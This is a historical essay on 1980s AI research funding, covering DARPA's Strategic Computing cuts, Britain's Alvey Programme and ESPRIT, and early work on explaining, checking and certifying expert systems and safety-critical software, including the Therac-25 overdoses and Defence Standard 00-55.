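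Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a popular history of AI, said that Schwartz cut AI "deeply and brutally". Roland and Shiman give budget figures that can be used to check this claim. The figures are in millions of dollars, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Fiscal year | Strategic Computing, total | AI within Strategic Computing | AI and robotics, all of the office's money | Expert systems |
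|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 68.2 | – | – | – |
| 1986 | 104 | 19.8 | – | 3.6 |
| 1987 | 102.3 | 22.9 | 47 | – |
| 1988 | 132 | – | – | 5.2 |
| 1989 | – | – | under 31 | – |
| 1990 | under 100 | – | – | 3 |

The total for 1986 leaves out $12 million that Congress reserved for a computing centre at Syracuse University. The American fiscal year starts in October, so 1989 was the first full budget under Schwartz's control.

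The cuts to AI were deep. Funding for AI and robotics fell by at least a third in two years, and funding for expert systems fell by about 40 per cent from its peak. The office's budget for basic AI research, which DARPA funded separately from Strategic Computing, fell by $13 million in one year to $21.8 million. Strategic Computing as a whole had its largest budget ever in 1988, so Schwartz was not just passing on a general shortage but had decided that AI deserved less.

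Whether Schwartz acted "brutally" depends partly on his manner, which people remembered differently. At Carnegie Mellon, researchers spent half an hour showing him measurements of their progress in speech, driving and language. He replied that he "didn't see any new ideas" and wrote an unfavourable report. But Edward Feigenbaum, the leading figure in expert systems, thought Schwartz had treated him fairly.

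Schwartz cut selectively. He gave more money to speech recognition, where DARPA's shared tests let researchers show measurable progress. Despite his report on Carnegie Mellon, he raised Navlab's budget, partly because of Kanade's reputation. He supported a planning system that the army was enthusiastic about and would soon take over. He also started new work on neural networks, machine learning, and benchmarks to measure progress in branches of AI. Neural networks, the basis of today's leading AI systems, had been largely absent from the original plan.

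The main losers were expert systems and the applications that depended on them. DARPA had hired two companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, to build general-purpose tools that anyone could use to create a large expert system. Neither produced one that the applications could use, and Schwartz ended their contracts. Later evidence mostly supports him on this point. *ARPA and SCI* points out that computers became as fast as the planners had hoped, but expert systems still could not use the extra power. By 1993 Frederick Hayes-Roth, a prominent expert-systems researcher, had concluded that the current generation of expert systems had no hope of producing general, human-like intelligence.

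Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director for research, had recruited Schwartz and pressed him to cut AI further. Robert Simpson, one of the AI managers, responded with a list of more than eighty AI systems that were already in use or working as prototypes. The list had little effect on Schwartz, but it persuaded Fields to restore much of the basic AI budget for 1991. Barry Boehm, who replaced Schwartz in November 1989, restored more after visits from leading AI researchers. He had also been sceptical of AI, and he chose smaller and more practical projects than those of 1983. The deepest cuts therefore lasted two or three years, which is still long enough to lose a research group. The companies whose contracts had ended did not get them back.

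Parallel computing did not do especially well under Schwartz either. In August 1988 Squires estimated that he needed $32 million, but development money stayed at around $20 million. The budget for putting the new machines in researchers' hands halved to $5 million in 1989. Parallel computing needed a bigger source of money than Strategic Computing.

### From machine intelligence to high-performance computing

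It found one in a plan that several federal agencies had been working on since 1983. Scientists wanted faster computers for their own research, and officials feared that Japan would take over the supercomputer industry. In 1987 the White House science office published a strategy for "high-performance computing", with Squires as executive secretary. The strategy proposed $1.74 billion in new money over five years.

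Squires and his colleagues took many ideas from Strategic Computing, including the pyramid, but left out AI and added computer networks. They replaced the robot scout and the pilot's adviser with "grand challenges" such as forecasting climate and designing drugs, which needed enormous amounts of arithmetic. Squires's own goal became a machine that could perform a trillion operations a second. Roland and Shiman argue that he had reversed ends and means by looking for problems to suit the computers he wanted to build.

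DARPA never announced the end of Strategic Computing. It published no annual report on the programme after 1988. In 1989 Squires drafted a plan for a second phase, but DARPA did not release it. The plan no longer gave machine intelligence its own layer of the pyramid and instead made it part of "software". Fields, by then DARPA's director, did not mention Strategic Computing when he testified to Congress in March 1990. The programme's funding ran out on 30 June 1993.

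The groups that built fast machines moved most easily into high-performance computing. Thinking Machines, a start-up whose Connection Machine used up to 64,000 simple processors, won $2.24 million towards a successor. Intel received $9.3 million to help build a large version of its parallel computer. In 1991 DARPA used its first $17 million for high-performance computing to start or speed up 41 projects. For 1992 the White House asked Congress for $638 million across all agencies. DARPA's share of the increase was $49 million, roughly half of Strategic Computing's total funding in 1990.

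AI researchers did not share in this growth. In June 1991 DARPA split its computing office in two, with Squires in charge of hardware and Boehm in charge of software and "intelligent systems". Research on speech and vision continued under Boehm, but neither office worked on general-purpose expert systems. The separate programme on written language had ended, and part of its work had moved into speech. Kahn had designed the pyramid so that faster computers would make AI possible, but DARPA could now fund the computers whether or not they were ever used for AI.

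The new label did not protect those who depended on a single sponsor for long. In May 1993 congressional auditors reported that DARPA had overemphasised hardware while the software remained primitive, and that it had bought few machines from rivals of Intel and Thinking Machines. DARPA removed Squires that August. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy a year later. Intel survived the change easily because it had other customers.

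### Whether the programme paid off later

The most striking claim of a return on the programme's spending concerns DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool. To move an army overseas, planners must work out which ships and aircraft should carry what, in which order and by which route. They had done most of this by hand, and a large move could take weeks to plan. DART used expert systems to produce a plan in hours and to compare alternatives. In 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, American planners used it to plan the move of an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf.

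Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time, said that DART had repaid thirty years of the agency's AI spending within a few months. *ARPA and SCI* takes the quotation from a 2002 article and comments that it might reflect the cost of war or the inefficiency of military planning as much as the merits of AI. Roland and Shiman repeat a more modest version, in which DART justified the AI spending within Strategic Computing. Neither work gives a calculation, and Reis had an obvious interest in the claim. It is reasonable to believe that DART was very useful, but the claim that it repaid all of DARPA's AI spending is an anecdote.

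DART is also weak evidence for the original plan, because it owed little to the general-purpose tools that DARPA had hoped to build. It was one of the small, practical projects that Boehm chose after 1989, built for one task with a user waiting for it. But it is evidence against abandoning a field completely after a disappointment, since Boehm needed people who still knew how to build expert systems.

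The argument that the autonomous driving research was worthwhile rests on the survival of the group at Carnegie Mellon, which continued to improve Navlab after DARPA cancelled Martin Marietta's vehicle. Interest in robot vehicles revived after the Gulf War in 1991, and DARPA began a new programme with the army's full support. The programme paid for Navlab II, a converted army truck that reached 62 miles an hour on the highway. By 1995 the university had built five Navlabs. None could do what DARPA had promised in 1983, but all were far more capable than any robot vehicle that existed then.

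*ARPA and SCI* traces the DARPA Grand Challenge, the agency's driverless car races of the 2000s, back to the vehicles of the 1980s, and argues that Waymo's robot taxis would not exist without those races. The link between the 1980s vehicles and the races is the weaker one. The review says only that the mixed results of the 1980s possibly encouraged DARPA, and more than a decade of other research separates the two. Navlab II also relied on neural networks, which the planners of 1983 had discounted. Strategic Computing did help establish the group at Carnegie Mellon and fund it through the worst years. The group then lasted long enough to benefit from better methods and a new sponsor.

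## Britain's Alvey Programme and the European funding that followed

British AI researchers had more warning of a funding cut than their American colleagues. The government launched the five-year Alvey Programme in 1983 without promising to renew it. Researchers and officials began work on a successor in 1985, but in January 1988 ministers rejected most of their plan and told them to seek European funding instead.

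### How Alvey spent its money

Of the £200 million of public money, £110 million came from the trade department, £50 million from the Science and Engineering Research Council (SERC) and £40 million from the Ministry of Defence, according to *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (Keliher, 1987). Keliher interviewed sixty-one people for this thesis while the programme was still running.

To get a grant, a company normally had to form a consortium with other companies or a university. The 50 per cent cap applied only to companies, and the state paid universities' costs in full. The research had to be "pre-competitive", meaning far enough from a finished product for rival firms to share it. The programme covered four areas: microchips, software engineering, IKBS and the "man-machine interface", which included speech, images, displays and ease of use. A few large "demonstrator" projects combined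 work from several areas. In one, the computer company ICL, the software house Logica and three universities worked with the social security department on a system that would contain all the rules for welfare benefits.

Brian Oakley, who had come from SERC, led a small directorate of civil servants and people on loan from industry. He feared that the Treasury would take back any money the directorate had not yet promised to a project. Ringrose (1994), in *The Bureaucratic Imperative*, quotes his instruction to his managers to "spend, spend, spend". They committed 90 per cent of the £200 million within 21 months. Payments to existing projects went on for years, but a group with a new idea in 1986 found little left to apply for, about two years before the programme ended.

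### Why AI became IKBS

The name IKBS distanced AI from the Lighthill report and, according to Georghiou, from the looser label "expert systems". IKBS covered expert systems, computer vision, speech and language, and logic programming.

SERC had designed a special programme for AI in 1981 and might have run it alone if the Alvey Programme had not been set up. In January 1982 a workshop at Abingdon proposed a national programme with IKBS as the leading area. The Alvey committee, on which chip and software makers had the most influence, then demoted IKBS, recommending £26 million for it out of a total of £352 million, the smallest sum for any of the four areas.

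The name probably made AI easier for officials to support, but it is hard to know how much it helped. Keliher attributes much of the change in attitude to the Japanese and American programmes, which would have made AI hard to ignore whatever it was called.

Once the programme was running, researchers applied for so much IKBS money that the directorate moved funds over from microchips. By June 1987 spending on IKBS had reached £51 million, nearly twice what the committee had recommended. Companies provided £18 million of this. Some of the growth came from a computer architecture programme that the directorate added in 1986 and counted under IKBS, where it took £16.9 million of the £32.9 million in public project money. AI in the ordinary sense therefore gained much less than the total suggests.

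### What the evaluators found

According to Ringrose, the directorate had no way to track its projects' progress until late 1984, when Oakley hired research-policy groups from the universities of Manchester and Sussex. These evaluators studied the programme while it ran, so they could report problems in time for managers to act. Guy and Georghiou (1989) named the method in *Real-time evaluation and the management of mission-oriented research*. But the evaluators had little influence over which projects were funded, because the directorate had committed most of its money before Oakley hired them.

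The trade department and the research council commissioned the final report, Guy's *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (1991). Georghiou, one of the evaluators, says they judged the technical aims largely met and found that Alvey had built a large community of researchers. Their overall conclusion was still downbeat. Britain's leading electronics firms were becoming less competitive, and few companies would or could turn the IKBS results into products. This criticism is more credible because the evaluators were working for the programme's own sponsors.

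Alvey's monitoring officers had seen signs of the same problem by 1986, when they graded industrial projects on technical progress and on commercial exploitation. Keliher reproduces their grades:

| Area | Good or excellent progress | Good or excellent exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Microchips | 82% | 43% |
| Software engineering | 73% | 39% |
| IKBS | 73% | 26% |
| Man-machine interface | 68% | 22% |

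Low marks for commercial exploitation are not surprising, because many projects were only half finished. But intelligent knowledge-based systems (IKBS) did considerably worse commercially than software engineering, despite matching it on technical progress.

One reason was that few people in British industry knew AI. In November 1984 Oakley was already worried that companies were doing too little IKBS research. More than half of the firms that joined the IKBS programme took part in only one project. Alvey paid for company employees to spend six months learning AI at a university or research institute, but by May 1987 only thirty-six people had done so. Losing one or two people could also end a small project. Cambridge University and a company called High Level Hardware had to abandon theirs after nine months, when two assistants left.

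The obligation to buy British caused further delays. Georghiou recalls that researchers on one project had to use a British computer when they wanted an American one, and that they compared the two to a Trabant and a Ferrari. Academics were particularly critical of their industrial partners. There were exceptions, such as POPLOG, a set of programming tools from Sussex University. Alvey paid for improvements to it, and the company Systems Designers had customers for it at more than 600 sites, but Sussex had developed it before Alvey began.

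Erik Arnold, a consultant at Booz, Allen and Hamilton, reviewed IKBS separately and was much more positive. According to *Contemporary Cybernetics* (1989), he found that the programme had been "a big success" in reviving British AI. The same summary says that when Japan announced its plans, probably only one British university department could do AI research. The revival was real, but that starting point must be exaggerated, since both Edinburgh and Sussex were active by then.

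Arnold's verdict is compatible with that of Manchester and Sussex. AI had recovered as a field of research, but the industry meant to use it had not developed. In *Look Back in Alvey*, Oakley reached a similar view of the whole programme. He thought it had created a pool of highly skilled people, but that funding research was not enough to build a high-technology industry. For the researchers, this meant few companies were likely to pay for their work when the state stopped funding it.

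### The Bide Committee's plan for a successor

Academics and industrialists on SERC's engineering board set up a working party on a successor to Alvey in April 1985. That October a minister told Parliament that the government would weigh any new proposal against plans for European collaboration (Hansard, 1985). In February 1986 Sir Austin Bide, chairman of the drug company Glaxo, took charge of a committee to prepare a proposal.

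Bide came from outside the computer industry, but his committee was not very independent of Alvey. Oakley and several of his managers attended it, and trade department officials drafted much of the report. Ringrose argues that they were protecting their own budgets. Her thesis tests whether officials behave this way, so she was looking for such evidence, but Bide himself told her that people "had talked themselves into a format for the next go round".

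In November 1986 the committee asked for £425 million of public money over five years. It wanted £300 million for research and £125 million for projects in which computer suppliers and users would develop new systems together. About £135 million of the research money would have covered Britain's contribution to ESPRIT, the European Community's programme for information technology. That left £290 million of the total for work in Britain, compared with £200 million under Alvey.

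The plan came fairly close to approval. By April 1987 Geoffrey Pattie, the minister responsible, had accepted the development projects in full and a smaller version of the research, but he decided to wait until after the June election to take the plan to the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. The Conservatives won, but Pattie lost his job. Lord Young, the new trade secretary, thought companies should pay for their own research and go to European programmes if they needed public help. In January 1988 Young offered £29 million over three years, to which SERC would add £55 million.

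A Treasury accounting rule strengthened the case against a large national programme. If the Community's research spending rose above its 1984 level, the Treasury took Britain's share of the increase out of the responsible department's budget for national programmes. The trade department, which was responsible for information technology, expected to pay £200 million towards ESPRIT's second phase. Growth in European research would therefore reduce the department's funds for research at home unless it won extra money in the annual budget round.

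Alastair Macdonald, a senior trade official, recalled that ministers thought information technology "has had its turn" and that other fields, such as space and biotechnology, deserved money too. Disappointment with AI had little to do with the decision. According to Ringrose, the NAO's *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology* criticised Alvey's weak monitoring and financial management, but it appeared in March 1988, two months after Lord Young's announcement, so it did not prompt the decision.

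In autumn 1987 the Manchester and Sussex evaluators, who were assessing Alvey while it ran, warned that research teams were already breaking up and that much of the programme's benefit could be lost. The electronics company GEC had dropped several of its Alvey chip projects that August, blaming uncertainty about what would follow. Ministers had the evaluators' warning before they made their decision, but it had no visible effect on the outcome.

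In *The Alvey Programme*, Ostler (1990) gives the best argument he knew for stopping. It came from Timothy Walker, the official who took over the directorate in November 1987. Walker reasoned that Alvey had tried to remove the barriers to collaboration, so there was no point in trying again if it had failed and no need to if it had succeeded. This is persuasive if collaboration was the main purpose. But Ostler, who worked in the same directorate from 1988 to 1990, replied that the government had also created a research community, which could not plan its work if support came and went every five years.

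### How large the cut was

Ostler writes that the government cut off 90 per cent of the money for domestic collaboration, but the budgets he compares fell by about half. Alvey had £200 million over five years, or £40 million a year. Its main successor, the Information Engineering Advanced Technology Programme (IEATP), had less than £60 million over three years, or just under £20 million a year.

Keliher's figures for Alvey and Ringrose's account of the 1988 decision provide a check on both claims. Ringrose puts IEATP at £61 million, close to Ostler's figure. It was the largest part of the £84 million that the trade department and SERC had together set aside. None of these amounts is adjusted for inflation, and adjusting them would make the falls larger.

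| Source of public money | Alvey, per year | From 1988, per year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All departments, IEATP only | £40m | £20m | Down 50% |
| All departments, full 1988 allocation | £40m | £28m | Down 30% |
| Trade department | £22m | £9.7m | Down 56% |
| Trade and defence departments | £30m | £9.7m | Down 68% |
| SERC | £10m | £18.3m | Up 83% |

The defence ministry had decided to pay only for defence research, so its contribution fell to zero. SERC's increase was less generous than it looks, for two reasons. Keliher reports that university funding under Alvey had grown from the planned £50 million to almost £70 million, or about £14 million a year, and the 1988 allocation also covered other subjects, such as superconductors. Even so, the cut clearly affected companies much more than universities.

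No comparison with Alvey's actual budget gives a fall of 90 per cent. The nearest match comes from comparing the £85 million a year that the Bide Committee requested with the £9.7 million that the trade department offered, which is 89 per cent less. Ostler does not show his calculation, so the match may be a coincidence. He also says that new rules limited how much the state could pay towards companies' costs, so few companies took up the money. Actual spending may therefore have fallen further than the budgets. But the best-supported figures are a cut of about half for the programme as a whole and about two-thirds for the departments that had paid for industry's share.

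### How the ten-year plan for IKBS disappeared

Both the Abingdon workshop and the Alvey committee wanted IKBS to run for ten years. The committee gave little reason beyond the difficulty of the research. The government approved five years and made no plans for after that, so the second half of the strategy was never funded.

The Bide Committee could have asked for that money, and David Thomas, Alvey's first director of IKBS, sat on it as SERC's representative. But the research budget it proposed had only four headings: £250 million for hardware, £200 million for systems and software, £75 million for demonstrators and £25 million for human interfaces. IKBS was one of several subjects under systems and software and had no budget of its own. AI had therefore lost its separate place in the plan before ministers rejected the plan.

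Staff turnover then removed the people who remembered the original intention. All four technology areas lost their first directors in 1986. Oakley retired in October 1987, and Walker replaced his deputy a few weeks later. The trade department moved the directorate into its own offices and renamed it. The directorate now had technical sections for devices, systems architecture and systems engineering, but none for AI. The plan for systems architecture included vision and speech, which also survived DARPA's cuts better than expert systems did. Staff on loan from industry could now stay for only two years.

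Ostler was responsible for IKBS in this new organisation. He reports that by 1988 a longer timescale was "completely lost to the tradition", and he was sceptical when Oakley claimed in a 1990 book that IKBS had always been a ten-year programme. Keliher's thesis quotes the Alvey committee's recommendation, which shows that Oakley was right, so within about five years the official in charge of the work no longer knew how long it was supposed to last.

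### ESPRIT as replacement funding

ESPRIT, the European Strategic Programme for Research and Development in Information Technology, also paid for joint research by companies and universities, but expected partners from several countries. Ringrose puts its size at 4.7 billion ECU (the European currency unit, a forerunner of the euro) over ten years, or roughly £3.1 billion. That was about nine times the size of Alvey, though researchers from all the Community's member states shared it. The first phase, from 1984 to 1988, had about £450 million of Community money, and the second, which governments approved in April 1988, had about £1.06 billion.

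Ostler thought ESPRIT was better for researchers because it continued indefinitely, but its renewal was delayed. Every member state first had to agree on the Community's overall research budget, and Britain held out for a lower figure until July 1987. Ringrose reports that many ESPRIT teams broke up or stood idle during the delay, which lasted about a year. Over the same months the British government was putting off its answer to the Bide Committee, so researchers who hoped to move from Alvey to ESPRIT were waiting on British ministers for both decisions.

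The European money may have replaced most of what British researchers lost. The trade department expected to pay £200 million towards ESPRIT's second phase, about 19 per cent of the Community's budget for it. If British groups received 19 per cent of the money in both phases, and each phase lasted five years, their annual income from ESPRIT rose by about £23 million. Annual funding fell by about £20 million between Alvey and IEATP. This estimate is rough, but the assumption about Britain's share is fairly cautious, since the *Financial Times* calculated in 1987 that the Community spent £1.25 in Britain for every £1 that Britain paid into its research budget.

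But the money did not necessarily reach the same people. In ESPRIT's first phase, companies with more than 5,000 employees held 47 per cent of the British contracts and universities held 25 per cent. Few academics had needed to apply while Alvey was funding their work, and by the time they did, competition was severe. By March 1988 the European Commission had received more than 1,500 proposals for the second phase, half of them with British participants. By November, 128 British organisations had won contracts, 68 of them for the first time. Ringrose thinks the shortage of money at home partly caused the rush, although the trade department also worked hard to help applicants.

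ESPRIT also favoured different work from Alvey. Keliher lists 106 projects from its first main round: 28 in microelectronics, 23 in office systems, 22 in information processing, 19 in factory automation and 14 in software. British groups took part in 13 of the information processing projects, the area closest to IKBS. The second phase emphasised industrial applications more, with a separate basic research programme mainly for academics. The change probably suited companies better than university AI groups. Under Alvey, 49 of the 103 IKBS projects had involved only academic researchers.

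These groups also could not rely on IEATP to pay for whatever ESPRIT left out. The British programme could support only work that complemented ESPRIT, and Macdonald described its purpose as "filling in Esprit cracks". Officials pieced together the Commission's intentions from British experts on its committees, then adjusted their own plans to avoid duplication. If ESPRIT changed direction, the British strategy had to change too. The official who managed this process called it "a dreadful exercise to coordinate". The process left little room for the kind of long-term national AI plan that the Alvey committee had recommended in 1982.

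## Research on checking and trusting computer systems in the 1980s

In 1989 the network of clubs and training schemes that Alvey had built around expert systems was breaking up. Shadbolt (1989), in *Expert systems*, reported that nobody had yet promised money to continue it. Two years later the trade department, which had been Alvey's largest public funder, helped to start the Safety-Critical Systems Club, which still exists, for engineers working on computer systems whose failure could kill people.

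This contrast suggests that research on whether people can trust a computer system may last longer when regulators, defence buyers or hazardous industries need the results than when an AI budget pays for it. Four bodies of work from the 1980s provide a test of this hypothesis: programs that explained their own advice, checks on the rules in expert systems, research on safety-critical software, and criticism of military AI by computer scientists outside DARPA.

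### Programs that explained their reasoning

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a medical expert system, in the 1970s, largely with money from American health agencies. They expected doctors to reject advice that came without reasons, so they had the program explain itself. A doctor could type WHY to see the reason MYCIN was asking for a test result, or HOW to see the way it had reached a conclusion.

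Suppose a car-repair program built the same way has concluded that the battery is weak, and now asks the owner how old it is. If the owner types WHY, the program displays the rule it is testing: a weak battery more than five years old needs replacing. If the owner types HOW to see how it reached the conclusion that the battery is weak, it displays the rule about dim headlights and a slow engine, along with the owner's earlier answers. The program can do this just by recording the rules it has used and the one it is working on.

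Such a record doesn't show why a rule is true. MYCIN had a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug discolours growing teeth, but the rule left this out, so a doctor who typed WHY would not learn the reason. William Clancey ran into this problem at Stanford when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students.

William Swartout's XPLAIN, which he developed at MIT and described in 1983, recorded the missing reasons behind a program's advice. His example was a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly excessive amounts. XPLAIN wrote this program itself by combining medical facts and general principles that Swartout supplied. One fact was that high calcium makes a dangerous heart rhythm more likely, and one principle was to reduce the dose when something makes the patient more sensitive to the drug.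 XPLAIN recorded each step, so if a doctor asked why the program asked for the calcium level, it could give the medical cause.

Swartout and his colleagues at the University of Southern California extended this method in the Explainable Expert Systems project, and DARPA paid for much of the work. Johanna Moore added a way to handle follow-up questions, so users who did not understand an explanation could ask for another. The work continued after DARPA cut AI funding in the late 1980s, and the group published a summary of its design in 1991. DARPA invited proposals for a programme called Explainable AI only in 2016, about twenty-five years later.

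Work on explanation continued in the intervening years. Simple WHY and HOW functions had already spread through commercial software. Shadbolt describes how Stanford researchers removed the medical rules from MYCIN and kept the rest, including the explanation functions, as a general tool called EMYCIN. Many companies then sold tools built the same way. In 2004 another group at the University of Southern California used the phrase "explainable artificial intelligence" for software that let soldiers question the simulated troops in a training game. The army needed that function for teaching, so explanation had found one user outside AI research.

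Lack of money probably explains only part of the gap. XPLAIN-style explanation needs knowledge written out as facts and principles, but AI was moving towards neural networks, which store what they have learned as connection strengths. Shadbolt wrote in 1989 that it was "virtually impossible" to obtain explanations of a network's behaviour. A generous sponsor could have kept Swartout's group together, but much of its technique would not have worked on neural networks.

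### Finding faults in a set of rules

A company that could not get a useful explanation from an expert system could at least check its rules for errors. By the mid-1980s several groups had written programs to do this. Stanford researchers published an early one in 1982 for ONCOCIN, which advised on cancer treatment, and Lockheed built another for its own expert systems. A set of four rules about car batteries is enough to show what these programs looked for:

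1. If the headlights are dim and the engine turns over slowly, then the battery is weak.
2. If the headlights are dim, the engine turns over slowly and the battery is old, then the battery is weak.
3. If the headlights are dim and the battery is new, then the battery is not weak.
4. If the battery is weak, then the engine turns over slowly.

Rule 2 is redundant because rule 1 gives the same answer in every case that rule 2 covers. Rules 1 and 3 conflict when a car has dim headlights, a slow engine and a new battery. Rules 1 and 4 are circular because the program determines whether the battery is weak by checking whether the engine is slow, which it may in turn determine by checking whether the battery is weak.

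To find missing rules, the checker lists every combination of facts. For example, a car's headlights can be dim or bright, its engine slow or normal, and its battery old or new, which makes eight combinations. The rules reach a conclusion about the battery in only three. A person then has to decide which of the other five matter. A car with bright headlights and a normal engine needs no diagnosis, but one with dim headlights, a normal engine and an old battery may have a corroded cable. Twenty yes-or-no facts produce more than a million combinations, too many to check this way, so real checkers divided the rules into small groups and looked for gaps within each one.

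None of these checks can show whether a rule is true. If rule 1 were the only rule, it would pass the first three tests, and the program would still diagnose a battery fault whenever the real problem was a corroded cable. Researchers called the internal checks "verification". They used "validation" for the harder job of testing whether a system gave good answers to real problems, usually by comparing its answers with those of human experts on a set of cases.

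Research on checking expert systems grew after the boom in those systems had ended. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence began a series of workshops in 1988, and European researchers held five conferences between 1991 and 1999. ESPRIT, the European research programme, funded this work in the years when DARPA was ending its contracts for expert-system tools. Its VALID project set out to build tools that could check expert systems written in different languages.

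Organisations outside AI also wanted this work. NASA engineers wrote some of the early papers because they wanted expert systems to help run space missions. In 1995 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the American electricity industry's research institute issued eight volumes of guidelines on checking expert systems and conventional software.

But by the end of the 1990s the field had largely lost its separate identity. Companies still used rules, increasingly within ordinary software, and fewer set out to build an "expert system" that needed its own kind of test. Regulators had wanted assurance about a technology their industries were considering, and they had little reason to pay for more research once those industries lost interest.

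Even at the height of the boom, the people who built expert systems had not made checking a priority. David Talbot, who had directed Alvey's software engineering work before returning to the computer company ICL, complained at the 1988 Alvey conference that too many IKBS specialists gave "unsatisfactory levels of attention" to whether a system was predictable and easy to maintain (ICL, 1989). Talbot spoke as a customer for these methods, and his complaint suggests that companies had a practical reason to want this research but that AI researchers were slow to supply it.

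### The Therac-25 overdoses

Conventional software also had problems, some of which killed people. The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that treated tumours near the skin with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. Only eleven of the machines were in use, but between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and the records of American and Canadian regulators.

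Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the state-owned company that made the machine, had used computers in two earlier models, which also had electrical and mechanical interlocks that cut off the beam if something was wrong. AECL left some of these interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. A single programmer had written the software over several years, reusing code from the older machines. The same faults existed in the previous model, the Therac-20, but had injured nobody because its interlocks cut off the beam.

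In March 1986, the operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, entered the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to the code for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and during that time part of the program failed to detect the change. The machine therefore produced the much stronger beam used for X-rays while the rest of its equipment was in position for electrons, so nothing in the beam's path reduced it to a safe level. Engineers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two tasks finishes first. Such faults are hard to find by testing, because an operator who types a little more slowly will not trigger them.

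AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the machine left out programming errors. The company put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the number. In February and March 1986 it told two clinics that an overdose was impossible and that no other incidents had occurred, although it had already learned of an overdose in Ontario.

Regulators forced AECL to fix the machine, but slowly. In November 1985 the Canadian authorities wrote to AECL asking for extra hardware interlocks and software changes. Four of the six overdoses happened after that letter. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the machine defective in May 1986 and then rejected one repair plan after another. In February 1987, after the sixth overdose, regulators in both countries told clinics to stop using it for routine treatment. The repairs included a circuit, independent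 of the software, that shut off the beam after a single pulse if the radiation was too strong.

The FDA's involvement gives the hypothesis at most limited support, because a regulator has a permanent reason to care about safety but can keep attention on an issue for decades without making much use of the research on it. Leveson (2017), reviewing the next thirty years in *The Therac-25*, thought the FDA's first response was impressive once it understood the accidents, but that its later follow-up was weak. She also reported that manufacturers in several industries were still replacing hardware protection with software and justifying it with made-up probabilities.

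### Public money for safety-critical software

British researchers were studying unreliable software before the Therac-25 accidents. In the early 1980s a group from industry and universities formed the Centre for Software Reliability, which soon had branches at City University in London and at Newcastle University. Researchers at City studied how to measure a program's reliability, and those at Newcastle studied how to improve it. The Alvey Programme supported both. In October 1984 the centre started a Software Reliability and Metrics Club, whose first meeting drew more than 100 people.

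Alvey's wider goal in software engineering was to make software production predictable and less dependent on what Talbot called "wizards". In 1988 he reported good progress on design methods and on notations for specifying exactly what a program should do. Companies were slower to use them, and he said "hacking" was still the norm in most projects. He recalled an American defence study which found that new ideas in computing took about eighteen years to go from clear definition to commercial use. On that timescale, a five-year programme would probably end long before companies would pay for its results.

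After Alvey, the terms of British support made the problem worse. Shadbolt explained that the government would pay up to half of a consortium's costs, but that universities received all of theirs out of that half. If a project cost £1 million and the university's share of the costs was £300,000, the government would pay £500,000 and the university would receive £300,000 of it. That left the companies £200,000 towards their costs of £700,000, or about 29 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if they had left the university out. Companies therefore had a reason to exclude academics. The research council could do little to help, since it could fund only a minority of the computer science proposals that its reviewers had rated excellent.

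The same government set aside money for safety-critical software. On 8 June 1990 an interdepartmental committee published SafeIT, a consultation paper on the safety of computer-controlled systems. According to a minister's written answer in Hansard's *safety critical software* (1990), the trade department ran the consultation with the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety. The trade department and SERC, the research council, then called for research proposals. *Contemporary Systems and Cybernetics* (1991) reports that £12 million was available, £9 million of it from the department. Each project needed at least three independent partners, two of them from industry.

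This was about a fifth the size of IEATP, Alvey's main successor, but all of it went to one subject. The money still came from the department and the research council that had paid for AI under Alvey. Regulators and hazardous industries helped without having to fund the research themselves, because they gave officials a reason to spend public money on safety when ministers thought information technology had already received its share.

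Researchers could also apply to sponsors that had nothing to do with computing. The Centre for Software Reliability's City branch joined two projects in 1993. *DATUM*, with the ship inspection society Lloyd's Register as a partner, studied how to combine different kinds of evidence that a program is safe. It ran until 1996, was worth £477,000 in total, and drew on funding from the government's safety-critical programme. *SHIP* studied design faults in hazardous industrial plants. Its 600,000 ECU came from the European Commission's environment programme, because the hazard was an industrial accident and software was only one possible cause.

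The British nuclear industry had its own research programme, which the Study Group on the Safety of Operational Computer Systems described in an appendix to *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (1998). Public funding for the subject also continued beyond the first £12 million. Aberystwyth University received £150,352 from a research council programme on critical systems to work on the safety of car electronics between 2001 and 2004. Its researchers came from AI, where they had built programs to analyse how electrical circuits fail. The safety budget was supporting people trained in AI when the label "AI" did little to help win grants.

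### Defence Standard 00-55

The Ministry of Defence had stopped paying for civilian computing research after Alvey, but it could still influence the field as a buyer. Its Defence Standard 00-55 set rules for safety-critical software in military equipment. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* (Tierney, 1991) traces the standard from its origins inside the ministry in the early 1980s to a controversial draft in 1989 and an interim version in 1991.

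The dispute was about formal methods. An engineer who uses them writes down in mathematical notation what a program must do, then proves that the program does it. For a machine like the Therac-25, one requirement might be that the beam never reaches full strength unless the X-ray equipment is in place. A proof would have to cover every order in which the machine's tasks could run, including the one that followed the quick correction testers missed. But it would help only if somebody had thought to write down the requirement.

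In April 1989 a defence minister told Parliament that consultation would settle how far the standard should make formal methods compulsory (Hansard, 1989). The 1991 version kept them as a central requirement. At its launch event, one company representative after another argued that the standard could not work and that nobody should try it. Formal methods were expensive and few programmers knew them. But for researchers in the field, a rule requiring defence contractors to use their methods was worth more than another grant, because it created customers for their work.

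The ministry issued a full version of the standard in 1997 but declared it obsolete on 29 April 2005, replacing it with a revision of a related standard, 00-56. Hamilton explains in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* that the revised standard no longer specified which processes suppliers had to follow. Instead, they had to write a "safety case", which is an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose. This gave companies more freedom, especially if they wanted to use software bought from others.

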